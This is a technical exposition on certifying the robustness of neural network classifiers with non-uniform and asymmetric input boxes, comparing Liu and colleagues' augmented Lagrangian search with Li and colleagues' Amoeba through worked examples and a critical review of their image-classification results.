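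The multipliers can never become positive. Suppose a rival has λ = −1 and, with ρ = 10, a round ends with v = 5. Then λ + ρv = 49, so the update sets λ to 0. That rival no longer affects the search unless a later box brings its v below zero. The method therefore identifies which rivals limit the box as it runs, so the user doesn't have to list them in advance.

### Algorithm 2

Liu and colleagues' Algorithm 2 takes the network, initial half-widths ε0, a number of rounds M, a value of ρ for each round, and a shrink factor η.

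1. Set ε = ε0 and λ = 0.
2. Minimise the augmented Lagrangian over ε by gradient descent, with the formula for y substituted in.
3. Compute v for the resulting box and update the multipliers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until M rounds are complete.
5. While v is negative for any rival, multiply every half-width by η.
6. Return ε.

Step 2 is the inner problem, and it takes up nearly all the computing time. The derivative of its objective with respect to the half-width εj is

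−1/εj + Σ min(0, λ + ρv)·∂v/∂εj,

where the sum runs over the rivals. The first part widens the feature's interval. The second narrows it, and its weight for each rival is exactly the multiplier that step 3 will store. Every gradient step needs v and its derivatives for the current box, so it has to run the whole bound calculation again. Liu and colleagues name this as an obstacle and suggest a remedy for future work, which is to use a faster, approximate bound during the search and a strict one at the end.

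The derivative can become large, either because εj is small or because ρ is large. If the search on the two-input network starts from ε = (0.01, 0.01), the box is certified and λ = 0, so the derivative is −100 for both half-widths. A step size of 0.01 would expand each half-width from 0.01 to 1.01 in a single step, past the certified boxes. The algorithm therefore limits the length of the gradient vector. If the vector is too long, the algorithm scales all its entries down by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the step.

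Each half-width εj must also stay positive. The logarithm enforces this in principle, since −log εj grows without limit as εj approaches zero, but a finite step can still make εj negative, where the logarithm is undefined. Liu and colleagues avoid this by writing εj = ζj² and adjusting ζj instead. If a step takes ζj from 0.1 to −0.2, the half-width goes from 0.01 to 0.04 and remains valid.

The paper requires only that ρ never decrease from one round to the next. Bertsekas recommends multiplying ρ by a constant not much larger than one after each round, and starting each minimisation from the previous result, as Algorithm 2 does. He also approves of Powell's rule, which raises ρ only if the violation has not fallen by a set factor since the last round. The optimisation package LANCELOT, as Nocedal and Wright describe it, begins with ρ = 10. If the violation is too large after a round, LANCELOT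 multiplies ρ by 100 and keeps the multipliers unchanged. Otherwise, it updates the multipliers and keeps ρ.

Step 5 shrinks the box. Liu and colleagues use η = 0.99, so each repetition reduces every half-width by one per cent. The loop ends if the network classifies the data point correctly by a margin of more than δ, because the bounds become exact as the box contracts to a point, and v then approaches the true margin there minus δ. The loop would run forever for a misclassified point, so an implementation has to check the point first. The loop can also be slow if the search ends far from a certified box, since halving the half-widths takes 69 repetitions. Liu and colleagues note that a few repetitions are enough when ρ is large in the last round.

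### The two-input network, round by round

The inner problem for the linear bound can be solved by hand. Let p = −min(0, λ + ρv), the strength with which the condition restrains the box. The derivatives are zero when 1/ε1 = 2p and 1/ε2 = p, so

ε1 = 1/(2p), ε2 = 1/p and v = 2 − 2/p.

In round one, λ = 0 and ρ = 10, so p = −10v = 20/p − 20. Multiplying by p gives p² + 20p − 20 = 0, whose positive solution is √120 − 10 ≈ 0.954. The box is (0.524, 1.048), the same as with the pure penalty, because λ is zero. The update then sets λ to −0.954, close to the correct value of −1.

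In round two, p = 0.954 − 10v. The same steps give p ≈ 0.998.

| Stage | λ during the stage | (ε1, ε2) | v | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 0 | (0.524, 1.048) | −0.095 | −0.954 |
| Round two | −0.954 | (0.501, 1.002) | −0.004 | −0.998 |
| One shrink by 0.99 | not used | (0.496, 0.992) | +0.016 | not used |

The violation falls by a factor of about 22 between the rounds, with ρ unchanged. A pure penalty would need ρ = 230 to make the violation this small, and its objective would curve about 720 times as strongly in the most curved direction as in the least curved, compared with 34 times in round two.

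Neither round produces a certified box, and further rounds wouldn't either. A third round gives v ≈ −0.0002, and later rounds bring v closer to zero but leave it negative. As long as −λ is below 1, the penalty has to supply the rest of the restraint on the box's size, and it can do so only if the box is too large. In other problems the iterates can approach the solution differently, as in the earlier example where x1 alternated between values above and below 1. The search therefore can't be relied on to end with a certified box, and here the shrink step is needed to obtain one.

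The shrink step leaves the final box with ε1·ε2 ≈ 0.492, compared with 0.5 for the best box under this bound. The loss of volume is much greater with many features. Shrinking a box with 784 features once divides its volume by about 2,600, because each interval becomes one per cent shorter and the factor 0.99 enters the product 784 times. Finer steps near the end would recover part of this loss, since any size that passes the check v ≥ 0 is equally valid for the certificate.

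The second round is normally more useful than this example suggests. Shrinking the box from round one directly, five times, gives (0.498, 0.996), which is slightly larger than the final box in the table. This works here because ε2 is already exactly twice ε1 after round one, as it should be, so only the scale is wrong. The ratio is right because v is linear and there is only one rival. When several rivals limit the box, its shape depends on the relative sizes of their multipliers, and scaling the whole box down cannot correct an error in those sizes.

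### What non-convexity costs

Even before the shrink step, the search may have settled on a smaller box than the bound allows. One cause lies in Algorithm 1. Because it keeps the better of two limits at each neuron, a box can pass if either limit is good enough. Suppose that for some other network the two calculations give

v = 2 − 4ε1 − ε2 and v = 2 − ε1 − 3ε2,

and that the method keeps the larger value. The best box under the first formula is (0.25, 1), with a product of 0.25. The best under the second is (1, 1/3), with a product of 0.33. Near the first box, the second formula gives a clearly negative v and is of no use, so no small change of shape leads to a larger certified box. A search that arrives there stays there, and returns a box with three quarters of the area available.

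The box the search finds depends on where it starts. On this hypothetical network, a search that begins with a small square and takes short steps reaches the better box, because the second formula gives the larger v for all squares, but a search that begins with a tall, narrow box may not. Liu and colleagues found that the best boxes around different images have similar proportions for the same network, and they suggest using the proportions found for one image as a first guess for the next.

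Convergence theory is of limited help here. The theorems in Nocedal and Wright concern only local solutions, and they require functions with continuous second derivatives. The function v has kinks wherever one limit overtakes another. Bertsekas notes that the augmented Lagrangian may have several local minima, and that his analysis applies only if successive rounds stay near the same minimum. Starting each round from the previous box makes this more likely but does not ensure it.

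Many implementations restrict the multipliers to a fixed range, which prevents a poor early round from producing an extreme value. Birgin, De Marchi and Mehlitz (2026) note that such safeguards give much stronger convergence guarantees, but that a suitable range is hard to choose in advance, so they let it grow during the calculation. Algorithm 2 has no such safeguard. Even with one, "global convergence" in this literature means only that the method converges from any starting point to a point satisfying the usual first-order conditions, which may not be the global optimum.

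If the search stops at a poor local optimum or before converging, the shrink step still reduces the box until v ≥ 0. As long as the bound is valid, this final check ensures that the box is safe, though smaller than it could have been.

### Why uniform boxes need only a line search

For a uniform box, bisection on the single half-width γ is enough, without multipliers or derivatives. In the two-input network, the linear bound becomes v = 2 − 3γ, and bisection starting from the range 0 to 2 finds the largest certified value, γ = 2/3, to within 0.001 after 11 evaluations of v. If the computed bound sometimes rises as the box grows, bisection may miss a larger certified size, but any size that passes is still certified.

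Finding a non-uniform box also requires the gradient, which takes a moderate multiple of the computation needed to evaluate v once. In the two-input network, the best non-uniform box has ε1·ε2 = 0.5, a modest improvement over 0.444 for the best uniform box. Algorithm 2 still ends with a crude line search, since the shrink step changes only the scale of the box found using the multipliers.

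## Boxes that reach further in one direction than the other

Liu and colleagues' search gives every feature its own half-width but keeps the box centred on the data point. A decision boundary close to one side of the point therefore limits the other side as well. Li and colleagues call their framework Amoeba, and it removes this restriction by searching for a left and a right limit separately. Their paper appeared online in September 2021 and, as the publication record shows, in the November 2022 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. (The word "asymmetric" has another use in this field. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, apply it to certifying only one sensitive class, because a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and never the reverse.)

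In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the data point is at 0.3 and the decision boundary is at 0.5. Using separate limits on the left and right increases the interval's length from 0.4 to 0.5. The left limit is the edge of the input range, at 0, because there is no decision boundary on that side.

### The problem and its special cases

Let aj be the left limit of feature j and bj its right limit, so that the feature may lie anywhere from xj − aj to xj + bj. (In earlier sections, a stood for the slope of a line and b for a layer's constants.) Amoeba minimises

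−(log(a1 + b1) + … + log(an + bn))

subject to the same condition on the margins as before. Each sum is the length of one side of the box, so the objective is the negative logarithm of the volume.

Setting aj = bj for every feature gives Liu and colleagues' problem, apart from a constant in the objective, and setting all the limits to the same number gives the uniform problem.

The definition also covers regions other than boxes. Li and colleagues describe each point in the region by a vector t. They multiply each negative entry of t by the left limit and each positive entry by the right limit, then add the result to x. If each entry of t can range from −1 to 1, the region is a box. If t instead has Euclidean length at most 1, the region in two dimensions consists of four quarter-ellipses joined along the axes. The paper works almost entirely with boxes.

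### Intervals alone

Amoeba leaves out the linear half of Algorithm 1 and propagates intervals only, starting from x − a and x + b. Fully connected layers follow the rule already given for interval propagation. Convolutional layers slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image and apply the same weights at every position. If K₊ and K₋ hold the kernel's positive and negative weights, the lower limits of the output are

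Conv(l, K₊) + Conv(u, K₋) + the layer's constants,

and exchanging l and u gives the upper limits. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, need no new rule, because pooling the lower limits and the upper limits separately gives valid limits for the result.

A convolution can be written exactly as a single multiplication by a sparse matrix, as Liu and colleagues show in an appendix, and interval propagation gives identical limits either way. Li and colleagues describe the matrix form as an approximation and present the direct treatment of convolutions as an advance on it. The direct form saves memory and time. The first layer of their small convolutional network for MNIST has six kernels of 3 by 3 weights, or 54 numbers in all. The equivalent matrix has 4,704 rows and 784 columns, or about 3.7 million entries, about 99 per cent of which are zero.

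The optimisation carries over almost unchanged. The formula for the slack variables and the update for the multipliers are the same, and the final loop shrinks both limits of every feature by the same factor until v ≥ 0. Li and colleagues write η for the penalty coefficient, which they start at 1. For an MNIST image, the optimisation now adjusts 1,568 numbers instead of 784, but each gradient step still needs only one bound calculation and one back-propagation.

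### The edge of the input range

In the two-input network, the arguments of the two ReLUs are at most b1 + b2 and b1 + a2. The interval bound is therefore

v = 2 − 2b1 − a2 − b2,

and a box passes if 2b1 + a2 + b2 ≤ 2. The left limit a1 doesn't appear, because lowering x1 can only lower the rival's logit. The search can then increase a1 forever, and the objective falls without end. The problem has no solution, and the value of a1 that comes out depends on how many gradient steps the search took.

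Something has to bound a1, and the natural choice is the edge of the input domain. Amoeba has no such constraint in its optimisation problem or its algorithm. The example with the data point 0.3 relies on one, since nothing else would stop the left limit at 0.3. In another example from the same paper, without this constraint, a classifier labels numbers above 100 as large, and the input 101 has a left limit of 1 and an infinite right limit.

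In a trained network each feature usually feeds many neurons, with weights of both signs, so probably few limits are completely free. Limits can still extend beyond the range of valid inputs. Li and colleagues scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, so a black pixel sits at −1 and its whole left limit covers values that no image contains. The certificate remains valid, because any part of a safe box is safe, but the volume is inflated, and the search may have reduced useful tolerance elsewhere to gain it. Liu and colleagues' symmetric boxes have the same defect. With separate limits, it is easy to fix by capping aj at the distance from xj to the bottom of the range and bj at the distance to the top.

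Other certification work does account for the domain. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) computes lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and accounting for the input range raised these bounds by 20 per cent on average. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, give every feature an explicit range. They aim to explain a prediction by listing intervals within which it provably stays the same. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) uses the domain limits in this kind of explanation, dropping a feature from the list once its interval has grown to cover its whole domain.

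### Sides of zero length

Suppose now that x1 cannot go below −2, so that a1 is at most 2. Since a1 costs nothing, the best box has a1 = 2. The condition leaves x2 an interval of length 2 − 2b1, and the area is

(2 + b1)·(2 − 2b1) = 4 − 2b1 − 2b1².

The area is largest at b1 = 0, where it equals 4. The best symmetric box under the same bound has an area of 1. But the larger box allows no increase in x1. It excludes the point (0.001, 0), although x1 can rise to 1 on its own before the classes tie. An attacker who can change every feature in either direction, even slightly, can always leave this box, whereas the symmetric box covers all changes of up to 0.5 in each feature.

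The asymmetry comes from the sum inside the logarithm, which makes the volume depend only on proportional changes in whole lengths. Raising b1 from 0 to 0.1 lengthens the first interval from 2 to 2.1, a gain of 5 per cent, but uses up 0.2 of the 2 units available to x2, a loss of 10 per cent. Extending a side that takes up a lot of this room therefore adds little once the opposite side is long. If x1 could not go below −0.5, however, the best box would have b1 = 0.25. The best b1 reaches zero only when a1 can be 1 or more.

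A bad local optimum does not cause the zero b1, because the negative logarithm of a sum is convex and the condition here is linear, so any local optimum is the global one. Loose interval bounds are not the cause either, because b1 is also zero in the exact problem. The inputs that are actually safe satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 2, x1 − x2 ≤ 2 and x1 ≤ 1, so the exact problem is to fit the largest box inside a region with flat sides. The University of Waterloo's *ECE 602* (2023), a final examination in optimisation, includes this problem and its solution as a convex program. With x1 ≥ −2, the largest safe box runs from −2 to 0 in x1 and from −2 to 2 in x2, an area of 8. The parallel-line bound gives a result between the interval and exact ones. With b1 = 0, it can certify x2 from −√2 to √2, an area of about 5.66.

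Unlike the examination problem, certification requires the box to contain the data point. The logarithm kept every half-width positive in the symmetric problem, but in Amoeba's it keeps only the sum of the two limits in each dimension positive. Li and colleagues define the limits as non-negative, but their algorithm has no step that enforces this. If b1 could be negative, the interval bound would favour b1 = −0.5, with x1 between −2 and −0.5 and x2 between −1.5 and 1.5. That box has an area of 4.5 and leaves out the data point. Writing each limit as a square, as Liu and colleagues do, prevents this. But when a limit is close to zero, so is the derivative with respect to the squared variable, so a side that has nearly vanished recovers slowly even if later rounds favour it.

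One alternative is to take the logarithm of each side separately and minimise

−(log a1 + log b1 + … + log an + log bn).

The gain from extending b1 is now 1/b1 per unit, which exceeds any fixed cost when b1 is small enough, so no side can vanish. If p is the share of a feature's interval that lies to the left of the data point, then

a·b = (a + b)²·p·(1 − p).

The new objective therefore still rewards length but also penalises an off-centre data point, and the penalty grows to infinity as the point approaches either end. In the two-input network, this objective divides the 2 available units equally among 2b1, a2 and b2. The table compares it with the other choices, including a simple variant that maximises volume but requires every side to be at least as long as the best uniform half-width.

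| Choice of box (interval bound, x1 ≥ −2) | Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, largest volume | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, largest volume | −2 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 4 |
| Asymmetric, logarithm of each side | −2 to 0.33 | −0.67 to 0.67 | 3.11 |
| Asymmetric, every side at least 0.5 | −2 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 2.5 |

Using a separate logarithm for each side reduces the area by 22 per cent, but the box then allows some change in every direction. At the edge of the domain, however, a logarithm can be undefined. A black pixel, for example, cannot get darker, so its capped left limit is zero. One would have to leave such sides out of the sum.

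Li and colleagues propose a similar objective for training. They suggest making networks more robust by "maximizing both" limits in each dimension, which differs from maximizing the logarithm of their sum.

The sum also leaves some limits undetermined. In the second row of the table, x2 could run from 0 to 2 or from −2 to 0 with the same area and the same v. This matters because Li and colleagues use b − a to explain predictions, taking a larger right limit as a sign that the feature's presence favours the predicted class. For x2, that difference could be anything from −2 to 2, although the network responds the same way to increases and decreases in x2. A search that starts with a2 = b2 keeps them equal because their derivatives are identical, but the result then depends on the starting point. Separate logarithms have a single optimum here, at a2 = b2.

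How often sides vanish in trained networks has to be measured. In these networks, v is only piecewise linear in the limits, and a side can stop shrinking where a ReLU switches on or off. Li and colleagues' main measure of size is the geometric mean of the lengths, which does not show whether a side is missing.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) looks for boxes that contain only adversarial examples, and also moves each lower and upper limit separately. For changes in pixel values, it maximises the sum of the lengths, which lets a few pixels shrink to a single value while most keep a wide range. For geometric changes such as rotation, which involve only a few parameters, the paper found the logarithm of the volume more effective because it favours ranges of roughly equal size. The logarithm discourages very short lengths for the same reason that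 separate logarithms would discourage a very short reach on either side.

The problem takes a different form for Rocha Filho and colleagues, who widen one limit at a time. In the two-input network with an exact verifier, widening x2 first gives a2 = b2 = 2 and leaves b1 at zero, while widening x1 first gives b1 = 1 and then a2 = b2 = 1. Their Twostep method limits the early expansions so that later features have room to widen. Its explanations covered up to 72.6 per cent more instances than those from unrestrained widening, but took about 56 per cent more computing time.

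### Larger networks and correlated pixels

Li and colleagues name three limitations. First, they haven't extended Amoeba to larger models or to more general architectures such as residual networks, in which shortcut connections carry a layer's output past the next few layers. They think the main difficulty is bounding the output tightly. Depth is a greater obstacle than shortcuts, because intervals lose more information at every layer. Liu and colleagues' appendix handles shortcuts with a version of Algorithm 1 that sums the contributions of all the paths between two layers. The second limitation is running time, which Li and colleagues think further work could reduce.

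The third is correlation between pixels. A change in one pixel can affect how far another may safely move, but a box gives each feature a fixed interval regardless of the other features' values. Li and colleagues suggest that a more complicated relaxation could take this into account. Liu and colleagues had earlier proposed rotating the box instead, using an orthogonal matrix whose entries would describe how the features vary together, but they left these "oblique bounds" to future work.

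In the two-input network, rotating the box by 45 degrees makes its sides follow x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Each ReLU then depends on only one of the new coordinates, and interval propagation loses no precision. The largest symmetric box it can certify is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, whose area of 2 is twice that of the best upright symmetric box under the same bound. For an MNIST image, however, the rotation matrix has 784 rows and columns, so the search would have to choose more than 600,000 entries while keeping the matrix orthogonal.

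## What the certified boxes measured

The experiments with both searches used small networks. Liu and colleagues trained the largest, which had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and about 5 million weights. No image was larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The results date from 2019 and 2021 and may not carry over to the much larger networks in use today.

Both teams began with synthetic data with only two features, so that they could draw the boxes next to the true decision boundary. They picked ten random points in the square from −1 to 1, gave each its own class, and labelled 10,000 further points by the nearest of the ten. Networks with two small hidden layers learned this task almost perfectly. In Liu and colleagues' drawing of 20 points, the non-uniform boxes cover more area than the uniform ones but are often shorter along one feature. Li and colleagues highlight a data point very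 close to a boundary. Both symmetric boxes around it are tiny, while the asymmetric box extends far in the direction away from the boundary.

### Non-uniform boxes against uniform ones

For real images, Liu and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers). All their networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers. They trained each network twice, once normally and once adversarially, with an attack that could change every pixel by up to 0.1. They scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so 0.1 is 5 per cent of the range from black to white.

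They measure a box's size by the geometric mean of its n half-widths, which is the nth root of their product. For a uniform box, this is ε. The table gives averages over the test images.

| Data and hidden layers | Ordinary training: uniform, non-uniform | Ratio | Adversarial training: uniform, non-uniform | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 0.0295, 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.0692, 0.1678 | 2.42 |
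| MNIST, 3 × 300 | 0.0309, 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.0507, 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 3 × 500 | 0.0319, 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.0436, 0.1167 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0134, 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.0208, 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | 0.0022, 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.0054, 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Both columns of boxes use the same bound, which makes the comparison fair in that respect. The gain therefore comes from letting the shape of the boxes vary, not from a tighter relaxation.

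The boxes are small. Digital images usually store each pixel as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.0078 apart on the scale from −1 to 1. The uniform half-width of 0.0309 therefore lets each pixel change by just under four levels. On SVHN, the average uniform half-width is less than one level even after adversarial training, so a box of that size contains no other image that a standard file could store. Gowal and colleagues certified MNIST images against changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.6 on the scale used here, but unlike Liu and colleagues, they trained their network to do well on the bound.

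After adversarial training on MNIST, the wider networks have smaller boxes. This may not mean they are less robust, because the bound also loosens as layers get wider.

The Fashion-MNIST row is uncertain. Liu and colleagues' June 2019 slides agree with the paper on MNIST and SVHN, but for Fashion-MNIST they list 0.0397 for uniform boxes and 0.0518 for non-uniform boxes with ordinary training, and 0.0446 and 0.1134 with adversarial training. Even the uniform figures are two to three times those in the paper, so the two sets probably come from different networks. Non-uniform boxes are larger in both versions. With ordinary training, the difference is 5 per cent in the paper and 30 per cent in the slides.

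Adversarial training increases the ratio on every data set in the table. For a randomly chosen MNIST image, Liu and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network had a long tail of pixels with very wide intervals. Some had half-widths of about 0.4, although the network's largest uniform box had a half-width of only 0.0568. They conclude that robust networks ignore irrelevant features and base their answers on fewer features. A likely reason on MNIST is that the pixels near the edge are almost always black. Ordinary training has little effect on the differences between those pixels' weights, whereas attacks during adversarial training also change those pixels, which pushes their weights towards zero.

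### Asymmetric boxes against symmetric ones

Li and colleagues used the same three image data sets, with 2,000 correctly classified test images from each. They added LeNet, a small convolutional network, to the fully connected ones. Their asymmetric boxes had a larger average size than both kinds of symmetric box on every network. On an ordinarily trained Fashion-MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, their average size was 1.41 times that of the uniform boxes and 1.33 times that of the non-uniform ones.

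These ratios depend on how Li and colleagues measured the symmetric boxes, which their paper doesn't make clear. Their formula uses the full lengths of the sides, while Liu and colleagues used half-widths. If Li and colleagues compared their full lengths with half-widths, the ratios in equal units would be about 0.71 and 0.67, and the asymmetric boxes would be the smaller ones. But they define the symmetric problems as special cases of their own, and applying their formula to those cases would double the half-widths. The units therefore probably match, though confirming this would require their code or data.

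It is also unclear which bounds the symmetric methods used. Amoeba uses only interval bounds, while Liu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 adds linear bounds. Linear bounds take far more computation, but the reported running times don't show this difference.

| Network | Uniform | Non-uniform | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | 1.26 s | 1.41 s | 1.51 s |
| MNIST, 3 × 500 | 1.85 s | 2.47 s | 2.76 s |
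| MNIST, LeNet | 1.23 s | 1.24 s | 1.24 s |
| SVHN, 3 × 300 | 2.63 s | 4.01 s | 4.79 s |

The running times are consistent with all three methods using intervals, although fixed overhead on a graphics processor could also hide a large difference in arithmetic. If the non-uniform method used Algorithm 1, Amoeba found larger boxes despite using a looser bound. If it used intervals, the ratio of 1.33 measures the benefit of separate limits but doesn't show that Amoeba beats Liu and colleagues' full method. Likewise, the small extra running time is the time added by separate limits only if both methods used the same bound. Otherwise, it also reflects the difference between the bounds.

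The input range also affects the comparison, because neither team limited its boxes to valid pixel values. Around a black pixel, half of a symmetric box's interval always covers impossible values, and the share can be larger for an asymmetric box.

### What the geometric mean hides

Li and colleagues raise 1.41 to the 784th power, because a Fashion-MNIST image has 784 features, and present the result, about 10^117, as the gain in volume. But 1.41 is a ratio of averages over 2,000 images, so its 784th power need not equal the ratio of volumes for any one image. The geometric mean avoids these huge numbers and is the better measure to report, though it has the weakness of treating every pixel alike.

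Suppose a uniform box has a half-width of 0.05. The network hardly uses 400 of the pixels, so the search can widen their half-widths to 0.4 if it halves the other 384 to 0.025. The geometric mean roughly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.103, even though the network's certified tolerance has halved on every pixel that matters. A single vulnerable pixel also barely affects the measure, since narrowing one interval a thousandfold lowers the geometric mean by less than 1 per cent.

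A box with a larger geometric mean therefore need not contain the uniform box. Under the linear bound, the best uniform box for the two-input network has half-width 2/3, and the best non-uniform box has half-widths (0.5, 1). The non-uniform box has more area but excludes the point (0.6, 0.6), which the uniform box covers. The search usually returns a box that does not contain the best uniform one. Any box contains a uniform box whose half-width equals its smallest εj. If the bound never rises as the box grows, that inner box is also certified, so it cannot be larger than the best uniform box. Against an attacker who can change every pixel by the same amount, the non-uniform box is at best equally good.

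*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proposes a stricter comparison, in which one certificate is better than another only if its region contains the other's. Its method uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, takes the most frequent answer, and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. The method maximises the region's volume while requiring it to contain the best uniform region. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues do not require this. In the two-input network, this requirement would leave no room for improvement under the linear bound, because only the uniform box satisfies 2ε1 + ε2 ≤ 2 with both half-widths at least 2/3.

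With smoothing, however, changing the noise also changes the classifier, so both measures can improve together. On one ImageNet network, Eiras and colleagues raised the average radius of the largest enclosed ball from 1.234 to 1.810 and the geometric mean from 1.234 to 1.981. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the gain applies in every direction. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) also report both in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, and describe the geometric mean as an auxiliary measure of size, not a formal guarantee. Neither paper that used the augmented Lagrangian method tabulates the smallest half-width, so readers can't tell how much uniform protection their boxes lost.

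The two kinds of box also serve different purposes. A fixed uniform budget describes what an attacker can do. A researcher can set it before looking at any network and then report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under that budget. The limits of a non-uniform box depend on the network and differ from one image to the next. A user who knows how much each feature can vary, as with sensors that have different errors, can certify the network against those errors directly without searching for the largest box. The search is more useful for studying which features the network is sensitive to, if the shapes of the boxes can be trusted.

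### Similarity of shape between images

Liu and colleagues noticed that the boxes around different images had similar shapes. They measured this with the cosine similarity of two lists of half-widths, ε and ε′:

(ε1ε′1 + … + εnε′n) / (‖ε‖·‖ε′‖),

where ‖ε‖ is the length of ε as a vector. The value is 1 when the boxes have the same proportions, whatever their sizes. Over all pairs of MNIST test images, the network with three layers of 300 neurons had a mean of 0.9774 after ordinary training and 0.9964 after adversarial training. The lowest value for any pair rose from 0.5038 to 0.9104. Fashion-MNIST was an exception, where adversarial training lowered the mean slightly, from 0.9805 to 0.9752, although it raised the minimum.

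They compare this with the extreme case of a linear classifier. Suppose that changing feature j by one unit changes the margin by wj, and that the margin at the data point is m. The box is safe if

|w1|ε1 + … + |wn|εn ≤ m.

The product of the half-widths is largest when all the terms on the left are equal, so εj = m/(n·|wj|). With a single rival class, the data point affects only m, which scales the box without changing its proportions. Liu and colleagues infer that robust networks have simpler decision boundaries, whose directions lie mostly in a low-dimensional space. They suggest using the shape the boxes share to measure how robust each feature is, independent of any particular image.

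The inference about boundaries goes too far, because the half-widths depend only on the absolute values of the weights, not their signs. For example, the boundaries x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 − x2 = 1 are perpendicular, but they give the same square box around the point (0, 0). With 784 features, boxes of identical shape could belong to boundaries facing in many different directions.

Because half-widths are all positive, even unrelated boxes can have a high cosine. Liu and colleagues mention that two random lists with entries between 0 and 1 give about 0.75. More generally, unrelated lists give about 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the entries divided by their mean, so c = 0.15 is enough for 0.978. Whether 0.9774 is evidence of a shared pattern therefore depends on how much the half-widths vary. We can estimate this roughly from r, the ratio of the non-uniform size to the uniform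 size. If the bound were linear and the half-widths log-normally distributed, unrelated boxes would have a cosine of about 1/r², which is 0.78 for the ordinary network and 0.13 for the adversarially trained one. On this estimate, the boxes for both networks share a pattern, and the evidence is much stronger for the adversarially trained network.

Li and colleagues correctly object that the large entries dominate the cosine, while the pixels that determine the answer have small ones. For example, two boxes could both have half-widths of 0.4 at the same 700 of the 784 pixels. Of the remaining 84 pixels, 42 have half-widths of 0.01 and 42 have 0.1 in the first box, and these values are swapped in the second. The cosine is 0.997, although the half-widths differ tenfold at every pixel that matters. A correlation between the logarithms of the half-widths, which gives small entries more weight,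 would be only 0.63.

As a replacement, they chose the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, with work measured as the mass moved times the distance it travels. They averaged it over pairs from 200 images. For LeNet with adversarial training on MNIST, the average for the full lengths a + b was 0.0573. They call this large because the average distance between MNIST images of different digits is 0.045. They conclude that boxes for the same network differ greatly, and more so after adversarial training.

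This measure has problems too. The paper doesn't specify what distance the mass travels or how the boxes were scaled to equal mass. It also applies the measure to the differences b − a, which, unlike mass, can be negative. The calculation therefore probably compares the two lists of values without regard to which pixel each value belongs to. If so, boxes with lengths (0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) would be at distance zero, although their cosine is only 0.47. The distance would also grow in proportion to the boxes, and adversarial training makes boxes larger. The comparison with digits means little, because pixel brightness and certified length are different quantities.

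Even taken at face value, the distances support only part of the conclusion. Adversarial training reduced the distance for a + b on four of the five fully connected networks but increased it on all three LeNets. Only the differences b − a became more varied on nearly all networks (seven of eight), and the volume objective can leave these differences undetermined.

Architecture largely explains the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that the adversarially trained fully connected networks produced an elliptical pattern for every MNIST image and a coat-shaped one for every Fashion-MNIST image, even for a boot. That agrees with Liu and colleagues. On LeNet, the patterns followed the outline of the particular digit or garment. The cosine also differed for LeNet. With ordinary training, it was only about 0.78 on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and on MNIST it fell slightly with adversarial training,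 from 0.9304 to 0.9234.

A plausible cause is the structure of the first layer. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weights, so the network can ignore the same pixel in all images. The first step of interval propagation also widens the ranges by the same amount, |W(1)|ε, for every image. A convolutional network's first layer treats nearly all positions alike, so differences between pixels have to come from later layers and from which ReLUs the image switches on. Liu and colleagues' claim therefore holds for the fully connected networks they tested, mainly as a statement about which pixels those networks ignore, but not for neural networks in general.

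### Boxes as explanations

Setting each pixel's brightness according to the half-width of its interval turns a box into a picture. Liu and colleagues did this for networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The pictures were mostly noise after ordinary training, but after adversarial training the intervals were narrow around the horizontal stroke that only a 7 has and wide along the vertical stroke that both digits share. They found similar patterns for 3 against 8 and for 1 against 2, and concluded that robust networks are easier to interpret.

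Li and colleagues also show direction, which symmetric boxes can't, by plotting b − a for each pixel. They take a larger right limit as a sign that the pixel's brightness supports the predicted class. For one T-shirt, the right limits were larger over the body of the shirt, and the left limits were larger where long sleeves would have been. They interpret this as the network recognising a T-shirt partly by the absence of long sleeves.

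They assessed these explanations on three criteria. They considered the explanations faithful to the network by design, because the explanations derive from its certified behaviour, and did not test this separately. To assess stability, they reduced the explanations of 2,000 images to points in a plane and found that points from the same class lay close together. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because images of the same digit already resemble each other, and reducing the images themselves in the same way might also separate the classes. For comprehensibility, they showed examples but did not study whether seeing the explanations helps people understand the network better.

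The pictures can also reflect a loose bound instead of the network, as the linear box for the two-input network does. They combine each pixel's own sensitivity with its share of a budget common to all pixels. For a linear classifier, pixel j could move by m/|wj| if all others stayed fixed, which is n times its half-width in the largest box. The half-widths still rank the pixels correctly by sensitivity in this case, but in a deeper network, interactions between pixels and a loose bound can change the ranking.

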